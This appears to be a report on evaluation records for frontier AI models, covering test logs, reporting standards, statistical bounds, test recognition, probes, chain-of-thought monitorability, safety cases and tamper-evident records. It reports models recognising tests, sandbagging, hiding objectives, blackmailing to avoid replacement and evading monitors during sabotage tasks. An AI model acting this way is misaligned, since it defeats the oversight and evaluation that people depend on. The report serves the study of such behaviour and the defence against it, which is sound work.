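If somebody corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score and records the editor's name and reason, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Rerunning a failed test creates a new log and leaves the old one in place. M's team could have corrected its four mistakes this way, and an auditor could have seen both the old count and the new one.

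By default, Inspect saves the raw messages to and from the model's servers only for the first few exchanges and for errors, though the tester can choose to save them all. The log records whatever name the tester gives the model, which may not identify a particular checkpoint. As UK AISI warns, whoever writes a log controls every field in it, so the format alone cannot prove that a log is genuine.

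STREAM and Inspect complement each other because STREAM better covers the purpose of a test and what the developer concluded from it, while Inspect better covers what happened during the run.

| Item | STREAM report | Inspect log |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Type of attacker, method and ability of concern | Only if the tester adds a note |
| Pass mark | Scores that would matter, and when the developer chose them | Only if the tester adds a note |
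| Model version | Version tested, and whether it matches the released one | Model name and settings |
| Safeguards | Which were active | The developer's own filters only if the tester adds a note |
| Elicitation | Description of the techniques | Prompts, tools and limits for this run |
| Attempts | Number of runs | Number of repeats, with each result |
| Answers | One example, with redactions if necessary | All of them, by default |
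| Grading | Rule, graders and level of agreement | Rule, scores and later corrections |
| Excluded runs | No separate criterion | Errors, retries and discarded items, with reasons for discarding them |
| Uncertainty | Required | A reader can calculate it from the scores |
| Decision | Conclusions, disagreements and what would have changed them | Only if the tester adds a note |

Other evaluation software produces logs in different formats, which makes it hard for a regulator to compare developers. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format and includes a converter for Inspect logs. The format requires information about the source of a result and the software used, but the date of the test is optional. A regulator that adopted the format would want to make the date compulsory, since a test run before the developer changed the filters may be poor evidence about the released model.

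### What published reports leave out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing.

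The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each practice from any of the reports, they found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met and 8 were fully met. Companies could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another's practices, as Stelling and colleagues found for safety frameworks.

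No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question from its tests, described elicitation in full or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, reported results from a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or complex planning.

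One of their comparisons shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor, o1, a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The test's designers recommend a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and when they ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and the designers published their recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. But a reader who did not know how much easier the single-answer version was could have missed an increase in a dangerous ability.

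Three reports are a small sample, and they came from companies that were among the most open about such tests. The reports also predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed since. The results are better evidence of which details developers tend to omit than of how any company performs today.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, covers published AI test results in general, most of which do not concern safety. It assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the data lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the maximum answer length. The median test had 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for.

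Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for repeating the test and developers had filled in 0.0%. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers could rarely compare two sources. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

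Reuel and colleagues drew on shared databases, so an empty field does not prove that the developer failed to keep the information. M's developer could keep complete records of the test and publish only one line. An outsider could not repeat the test whether the records were unpublished or never kept, but a regulator with the power to demand records could obtain unpublished ones.

### Dangerous content and leaked test items

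Publishing full logs would raise the same security and trade-secret problems as publishing a developer's other sensitive records. The answers in a biology test might help someone make a weapon, and a detailed account of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

The record should still include some of the test material despite these risks. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a biology question with the pathogen and the crucial steps blacked out, which still shows readers how difficult the task is. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one question carries much less risk of contaminating training data than publishing the whole test. For tests published online, OpenAI recommends password protection and "canary strings", distinctive pieces of text that let developers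 find test material and remove it from their training data. Canary strings work only if developers filter for them.

Developers can give the more sensitive material to a regulator or auditor and leave it out of the public report. Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for withholding a sensitive detail if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about it. Brundage and colleagues propose that the public receive a summary or redacted version of an audit report, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full text. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems.

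This answers the objection to publishing full logs, but the public still has to rely on the independent party's word, so that party's statement should specify what it examined. "We reread 500 of M's 10,000 answers and every refusal that contained computer code, and found four errors" gives readers a good idea of how far to trust the result without revealing any of the attack code.

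## What evaluation records can and cannot prove about a learned system

Even a complete and honest record of M's test does not prove how M will behave with its users. Engineers who write safety software for aircraft have a milder version of this problem, because they can read the code as well as test it. Nobody can yet read M's weights as engineers read code, so M's developer must rely much more on tests.

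### Tracing requirements to code

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for certification. Its strictest level, Level A, covers software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident.

Suppose a requirement reads "sound a warning if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its landing gear up". The developer links it to the lines of code that check the altitude and the gear, and to the tests of those lines. The links run in both directions, so an inspector can also find code that isn't linked to any requirement and ask what it is for. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests can show this for the warning, which should sound when the aircraft is low with the gear up and stay silent when it is low with the gear down or high with the gear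 up.

M's developer can write the requirement "refuse requests for help with cyberattacks", but it can't link that requirement to any line of code. Training adjusted billions of numbers until M refused most such requests, and the developer doesn't know which of those numbers produce the refusals or what else they affect. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either, because almost any request to M runs the same arithmetic. A single question about the weather could exercise most of the program. If the developer later trains M to write better poetry, M's answers to hackers may change too, and there is no link between the requirement and the code that would flag the change.

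For systems that learn from data, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed what it calls "learning assurance". Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks a developer, among other things, to:

- define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as the types of runway, the light and the weather;
- show that the data are accurate and cover those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data;
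- document how it trained the model and chose the final version;
- measure how well the model handles new data and whether small changes in the input upset it;
- check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one it trained.

The developer still traces each requirement, but to data and measured performance instead of lines of code. This suits a system that looks for runways in camera images, because engineers can list most of what the camera will see, but M's users can type anything. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) adds that safety engineers usually assess a system under stated conditions and in its intended use, leaving aside adversarial use, which is all that the claim about M covers.

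### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose M complies with a fraction *p* of harmful requests. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* of them all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

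To support the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, the team therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a single failure. A claim of fewer than one in a million would take about 3 million. The price rises with each failure:

| Cases of compliance found | Tests needed to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |
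| 10 | about 17,000 |

M's 10,000 requests would have been more than enough if M had refused them all. Because M complied with 10, the team would have needed about 17,000 requests in total, with no further failures. The team also has to fix the number of tests in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will sometimes pass a bad model by luck.

Aviation shows the limits of testing as evidence of safety. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by testing alone, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, calls for traceable requirements and disciplined development largely because no one can test for that long. Frontier AI developers can't run enough tests either, and their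 models' learned behavior isn't written as code that can be traced to requirements.

The bound also depends on two assumptions that are easy to break.

The upper bound of 1 in 1,000 assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose M's team had written 30 requests and reworded each one 100 times. If M always handled every rewording of a request the same way, the 3,000 tests would count as only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound would be about 95 in 1,000.

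OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. OpenAI now says that tests should reflect the mix and length of the tasks a model does in real use.

Attackers break the second assumption on purpose. If one request in 100,000 reliably gets M to comply, a random sample of 3,000 will miss it 97% of the time. An attacker who finds it can send it every day and share it with others. The bound still holds for the average request, but the developer now has to worry about the attacker's request instead. A test of safeguards therefore needs skilled people trying to defeat them as well as a large sample.

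### The argument that tests cannot rule out hidden objectives

So far M has been a passive object, like a batch of light bulbs. A more capable model might behave well because it recognises a test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behaviour therefore cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues without revealing it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

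1. AI laws and standards increasingly call for evidence that models lack hidden objectives and will not escape control.
2. Behavioural tests record only what a model does in the test.
3. A model that hides an objective during testing can leave the same record as a model that never had one.
4. A record that fits both models equally well gives no reason to prefer one explanation.
5. So behavioural tests, however many, cannot verify that the objective is absent.

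Premise 1 is the weakest as a description of the law. Seth and Sankarapu classified 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks by the kind of access their evidence seems to assume, but checked only four against the original texts. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, including a model evading control. Seth and Sankarapu infer that this covers hidden objectives, which the law does not mention. They also wrongly say that it has no civil penalties. They concede that many of these rules may be intended to require a sound process, not proof about the model. Their argument doesn't need the premise, though, because a developer that tells the public its model has no hidden objectives needs evidence for that whether or not a law requires it.

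Premise 2 is true by definition, and premise 4 is sound. The argument depends almost entirely on premise 3, especially on how consistently a model can hide an objective.

#### The same argument with numbers

Suppose a model detects 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them. It treats the other 10% as real use and misbehaves in 5% of those, so its chance of failing any one test is 0.5%. The developer would probably see no failures in a suite of 100 tests (about a 61% chance), but the chance of seeing none in a suite of 1,000 is less than 1%.

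| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that 100 tests are all clean | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For every tenfold cut in the share of unrecognised tests, the developer must run ten times as many tests. This is expensive but possible in principle until recognition is nearly perfect. Seth and Sankarapu's conclusion holds strictly only in the bottom row.

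Recognition also distorts the measured failure rate. The model in the second row misbehaves in 0.5% of tests and 5% of real conversations, assuming it never mistakes a real conversation for a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the upper bound on its failure rate in real conversations after *n* clean tests is about 3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*)). With 3,000 clean tests and *r* at 90%, the bound is 1 in 100. It would be 1 in 1,000 if the model recognised none of the tests. A developer with no estimate of *r* cannot calculate a bound.

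The table also assumes that the model recognises tests at random. If every test in a suite shares some giveaway, such as a fictional company with an implausible name, the model may recognise all of them, and running 10,000 more from the same suite would add no evidence. A model might also act on its objective only in a situation that no tester can stage convincingly. It would then recognise nearly all the tests that matter, even if it is easily fooled by others.

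Seth and Sankarapu still accept behavioural tests as sufficient for measuring bias, checking specified kinds of robustness and showing that a model *has* an ability. Tests can also reveal misbehaviour that a model does not hide, and one clear failure can prove that a problem exists, although passing thousands of tests only makes a problem less likely. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

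### How often models recognise tests

The argument depends on how well models can tell tests from real use, which researchers can measure at least roughly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of both and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92.

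A score of 0.83 is far from the bottom row of the table. A model that is unsure whether it is being tested can still behave well in 99% of tests if it does so whenever it has the slightest suspicion, but then it will also behave well in much of its real use. Under the standard statistical assumption of bell-shaped scores with equal spread, a model at 0.83 would have to treat about 84% of real conversations as tests, which would leave it few occasions to pursue a hidden objective.

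This is only partly reassuring. The researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can answer the question may not raise it unprompted. But the models date from 2025, and later ones may well be better at it. A model also needs to identify only a few real conversations with confidence, perhaps from details a tester would struggle to fake.

Other research suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models into an invented company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it thought it was being tested. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so recognition might not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer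 that reported only the average would have hidden this difference.

That study relied on what the model wrote about its situation. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a developer that counts only written remarks will underestimate *r* when this happens. If such remarks become rarer from one model to the next, the newer model may be worse at recognising tests or may just mention them less often.

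#### Elicitation gaps

A similar problem affects claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better prompts, tools or further training. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) found that most of the techniques it surveyed raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Although the techniques have changed since, a low score still shows only what the testers could get the model to do with the methods they used.

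The gap could also be deliberate, since a model can "sandbag", or underperform on purpose. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute trained five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, which suggests that an auditor who suspects a hidden ability should ask for permission to train the model as well as question it. But the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

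### Evidence from inside the model

If two models can leave the same record of answers, an auditor might look for a difference in how they produce them.

#### Probes

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict something about the model's state, such as whether an answer is deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of other answers. In another study they cite, a probe showed that a reasoning model's inclination to refuse a harmful request dropped sharply just before it answered, which a reader could not have seen from the answer alone.

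A false alarm rate of 1% is still high when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of a million answers are deceptive. A probe with this false alarm rate that catches 95% of them would flag 95 deceptive answers and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be right. Probes are therefore better for choosing which answers an auditor should read than for deciding whether an answer is deceptive. OpenAI already uses similar classifiers to inspect activity at every step of a model's output and pass possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company estimates that its monitoring system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

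A probe's failure to detect deception is also weaker evidence than its success rate suggests. Researchers train and test probes on deception they already know about, often because they set it up. If a model represents its own hidden objective differently, the probe may miss it, and the auditor faces the problem in premise 3 again with a new kind of record. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence could turn out to be just as fragile.

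Their answer is to combine three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that predicts the behaviour, with a minimum score of 0.95 on the 0.5-to-1 scale;
- "activation patching", in which researchers replace some of the model's activations to see whether the behaviour changes, and so whether those activations help cause it;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the relevant structure appeared during that training.

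An independent party would set the minimum scores, reproduce each result and publish the outcome even if it failed. This would make it harder for a developer to satisfy one measure by accident or design. But the verifier must be able to check the behaviour on separate examples. The proposal's illustration is a model's refusal to help make biological weapons. The pilot would strengthen a claim like the one about M long before it could show that M has no hidden objective. According to the proposal, the full set of tests is also out of reach for the largest models, because current secure hardware can't run them at reasonable cost.

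#### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams investigate it without knowing the objective. The organisers can measure how often an audit succeeds because they know the right answer, which auditors of a real model never do.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that scored its answers. Three of the four teams that investigated the model worked out this objective. The fourth could only send the model requests, without access to its weights or training data. Seth and Sankarapu treat this result as evidence for tools that examine a model's internals. It is better evidence for access in general, because the successful teams also had the training data, and searching it may have helped them as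 much as studying the model's activations.

One game also gives little evidence of an auditor's success rate. By the formula for clean tests, a team would need to find 29 planted objectives in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1 in 10. Even then, the figure would apply only to planted objectives. An objective that arose by accident during training might be more complex or less consistent, and a team can't plant a representative sample of objectives that nobody has found yet.

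The games are still among the most useful additions to an audit. If auditors report finding nothing in M, a regulator can ask how often the same people found something that was there when they had the same access and number of days.

#### Recorded chains of thought

A chain of thought is easier to read than activations and can reveal a plan to cheat before the model acts. But it is evidence about the model's reasoning only to the extent that the model writes that reasoning down, a property OpenAI calls "monitorability".

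OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could underperform in tests unnoticed and sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the model card called the decline "substantial".

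OpenAI gave reasons not to overinterpret these findings. They came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in ordinary-looking text. Astra also violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

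The last figure is hard to interpret because monitorability also fell. If Sol and Astra each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitors caught 90 of Sol's cases but only 45 of Astra's, Astra would draw half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's other tests make this less likely to be the whole explanation, but an auditor would want to know how many flags were based on what the models did and how many on what they wrote.

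How a developer trained a model also affects how reliable its chain of thought is as evidence. OpenAI discovered that automated graders had access to the chain of thought during some training of recent models, which is the kind of training pressure METR had asked Anthropic about. OpenAI published an analysis of whether this had damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with it. An auditor cannot detect this kind of problem from the chains of thought alone and also needs the training records.

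The design of future models could matter even more. Astra reportedly uses "looped" transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more reasoning before writing anything. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until humans could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

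### Joining the evidence in a safety case

None of this evidence is conclusive, so a developer has to explain why it is sufficient when taken together. A safety case is that explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies safety cases to developing a model as well as to deploying it.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for a model's safety into four kinds: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) applies similar reasoning to models that might covertly pursue goals of their own.

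For M, suppose the developer wants to argue that it can safely let the model work on its internal systems. The first three kinds of argument might look like this:

| Argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| M could not do serious damage | Capability tests with strong elicitation | Better prompts or training that raise the scores |
| Controls would stop M if it tried | Staged attacks on the sealed test environment and the monitors | A gap in the environment; a fall in monitorability |
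| M would not try | Behavioural tests, probes and a blind audit | Frequent recognition of tests; auditors who miss planted objectives |

The arguments can support one another, but a safety case that multiplies their miss rates needs evidence that their errors are independent. Suppose the behavioural tests, the probe and the chain-of-thought monitor would each miss a dangerous model 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it about 1 time in 8,000. If they share a weakness, for example because the developer tuned all three on the same staged examples of deception, they could miss it together 5% of the time, 400 times as often.

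#### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new behaviour emerges with each increase in ability.

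The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. Several of them deal directly with the weaknesses in the evidence described above. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should:

- track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress;
- keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought;
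- store transcripts of agents' work so that nobody can alter them;
- monitor runs live, and pause a run automatically if a serious alert occurs.

The guidelines also call for a record of dissenting views and for approval by senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. They cover only RL training, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had since introduced safety cases. It also said that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

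#### The critics

Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list and wants OpenAI to follow them, but doubts that completing every item would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list covers only the dangers its writers thought of. He also wants developers to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would improve the evidence, because a failed attempt reveals as much about a model's intentions as a successful one.

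In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to the wider idea of letting a company proceed whenever outside auditors find its safety case convincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue, and companies could carry on as before with a stamp of approval like the one the Nimrod had. He also thinks that blocking dangerous deployments may come too late and does not address other risks, such as the theft of a company's research.

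Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, argues that the difficulty starts with the first step of any safety case, drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. Engineers normally put what the designer controls inside the boundary and assess the system under specified conditions outside it. He argues that applying these methods to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work. The boundary can also fail in practice. If a safety case had drawn it around the test environment, the case would have described the wrong system once the agents that broke into Hugging Face left that environment.

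These objections matter much less for a weak model. If M can't write working attack code even with strong elicitation, its developer can argue that M is safe because it lacks the ability, and behavioural tests are good evidence for that. OpenAI can no longer make this argument about Astra and cyberattacks, because it says that Astra meets its Critical threshold. It has to argue that controls would stop Astra or that Astra would not attempt an attack, and a fall in monitorability weakens the evidence for both claims.

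On 30 November, OpenAI suggested industry-wide limits on how capable models may become before developers show that their safeguards are adequate. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company would set common benchmarks using perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and could help determine when a model is capable enough to need stronger monitoring. It does not measure how much of the model's misbehaviour the monitors would catch, so a regulator would still need results from tests where the right answer was known in advance.

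## Showing that records are genuine and describe the deployed model

Before relying on the folder on M, an auditor needs to know whether anybody has altered it since March, whether the test ran on checkpoint 7, and whether users now get that checkpoint with the same safeguards. A developer could hand over an unaltered record of a test on the wrong model, or of a genuine test on a model it replaced in April. Even a genuine result does not prove that M is safe, because M may have detected that it was being tested.

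### Detecting altered records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

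M's developer could compute the hash of its folder on 13 March and send it to the regulator, who records when it arrived. This time-stamped commitment reveals none of the attack code. When the developer hands over the folder in December, the regulator computes the hash again. If somebody has changed even one verdict from "complied" to "refused", the two hashes will not match.

Outsiders may be able to work out a short record from its hash. If the developer committed only to the sentence "M complied with 6 of 10,000 requests", anyone could hash all 10,001 possible versions and see which one matched. The developer therefore adds a long random number to the text before hashing it and keeps the number secret until disclosure.

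The developer can also build a Merkle tree by hashing each of the 10,000 answers, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one hash remains. The developer can then disclose any single answer along with 14 other hashes that prove it was in the original set. An engineer who holds the final hash could pick 500 answers at random, and the developer could not swap a bad one for a better one.

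An append-only log protects a series of records. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, as in this invented example with shortened hashes:

| Entry | Record | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 March: M complied with 14 of 10,000 | None | a91c |
| 2 | 13 March: M complied with 6 of 10,000 | a91c | 7e02 |
| 3 | 20 April: filter version 5 replaces version 4 | 7e02 | c5d8 |

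If the developer deletes the run of 5 March, entry 2 no longer contains the right hash. The developer can recompute the later entries to hide this, but the log will then no longer end in c5d8, and a regulator who kept that hash would notice. If no outsider has it, the developer can rewrite the whole log without being detected.

All of this takes little computing power, since an ordinary laptop can hash 10,000 answers in under a second. But it protects only what somebody recorded. If the team never logged the run of 5 March, the log would show no sign of the omission. The log would also preserve the four misjudged answers as exactly as the correct ones. The developer could also commit to two folders and later disclose only the more flattering one, unless the regulator can see how many commitments the developer made.

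### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

Developers also revise their published safety frameworks, and readers may not learn what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and stored a SHA-256 hash of each file. It then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. It classed a change as "material" if it affected what a commitment covered, the threshold that triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what followed from a result.

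For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. xAI had published no account for any of its four revisions. In the other eight pairs, Zhu found 392 material changes:

- The developers announced 140 of them (36%).
- They mentioned the commitment or its general subject in 134 cases (34%), but not what had happened to it.
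- They left out 118 entirely (30%).

The study's headline figure, that 64% of changes were silent, combines the last two groups.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the stricter count, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Counting only complete omissions narrows the gap to 33% versus 30%, so developers described weakening changes more vaguely than strengthening ones but were hardly more likely to omit them.

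Some of the examples are important:

- **Google DeepMind** had a threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its rate in 2020 to 2024. It dropped the number and the years, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- **OpenAI** replaced a promise to keep enabling external research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its list of changes mentions this.
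- **Anthropic** replaced a commitment to pause in its first framework with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Its account left this out.
- **Meta** changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its list of changes stated this plainly.

Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version label. Eight of the replacements made no material changes and mostly corrected typing errors, links and formatting. In the ninth, version 1.1 of Meta's framework, Meta changed the scope to exclude models that only match the most advanced ones, and changed the condition for withholding a model. The hash of the original file begins 9fa301d and that of the replacement begins 8f88ef3, so anyone who had kept the first hash could tell that the file had changed, but would have had to compare the texts to learn whether the change was material.

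The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did the first round of classification and the independent checks, and Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. When two checking models judged whether a developer had announced a change, their agreement with Zhu's final classifications was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Grouping the changes by section of the framework also lowers the headline figure from 64% to 49%. The study does not show that any company meant to hide a change.

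A general description of changes can satisfy both SB 53's duty to justify material changes and the EU Code of Practice's requirement for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would at least show every edit. Anthropic has published such copies for five revisions, but not for its largest, when it fully announced only 28 of 86 material changes.

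### Running a test in sealed hardware

Hashes cannot show that the 10,000 answers came from M. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run AI tests inside one:

1. The enclave starts from a published program. The hardware computes a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract.
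2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the scoring code, so that only the enclave can open them.
3. The enclave runs the test and outputs an overall score.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, questions and code, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

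The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model on them, and the auditor never gets the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Amazon's enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. To fit it into memory, they compressed its weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version that ran on a graphics processor (GPU) and was set up to read longer inputs. The design lets an enclave certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. A compressed M might refuse more or fewer requests than the M that users get.

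The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, while the GPU produced 202. If M were this small and each of its 10,000 answers had 300 tokens, the test would take 19 days in the enclave and about four hours on the GPU. It would cost about $174 in the enclave and $4 on the GPU, or 48 times as much in the enclave. The paper's summary gives a lower ratio, 21.7, but this matches a run on ordinary processors *without* an enclave. The team expects that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but did not test this.

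Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make results harder to fake, but a breach of any one enclave could then leak the weights.

Even a flawless enclave would sign a wrong result if the test itself were flawed. For example, if the scoring code counted M's four disguised cases of compliance as refusals, the enclave would sign "6 in 10,000". The design also assumes that nobody blocks the enclave's messages. A developer that controlled the network connection could stop a bad score from reaching the public log, so the auditor should log the start of every run as well as the result.

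### Proving a computation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The person checking the proof relies on mathematics and cryptography instead of trusting a chip maker.

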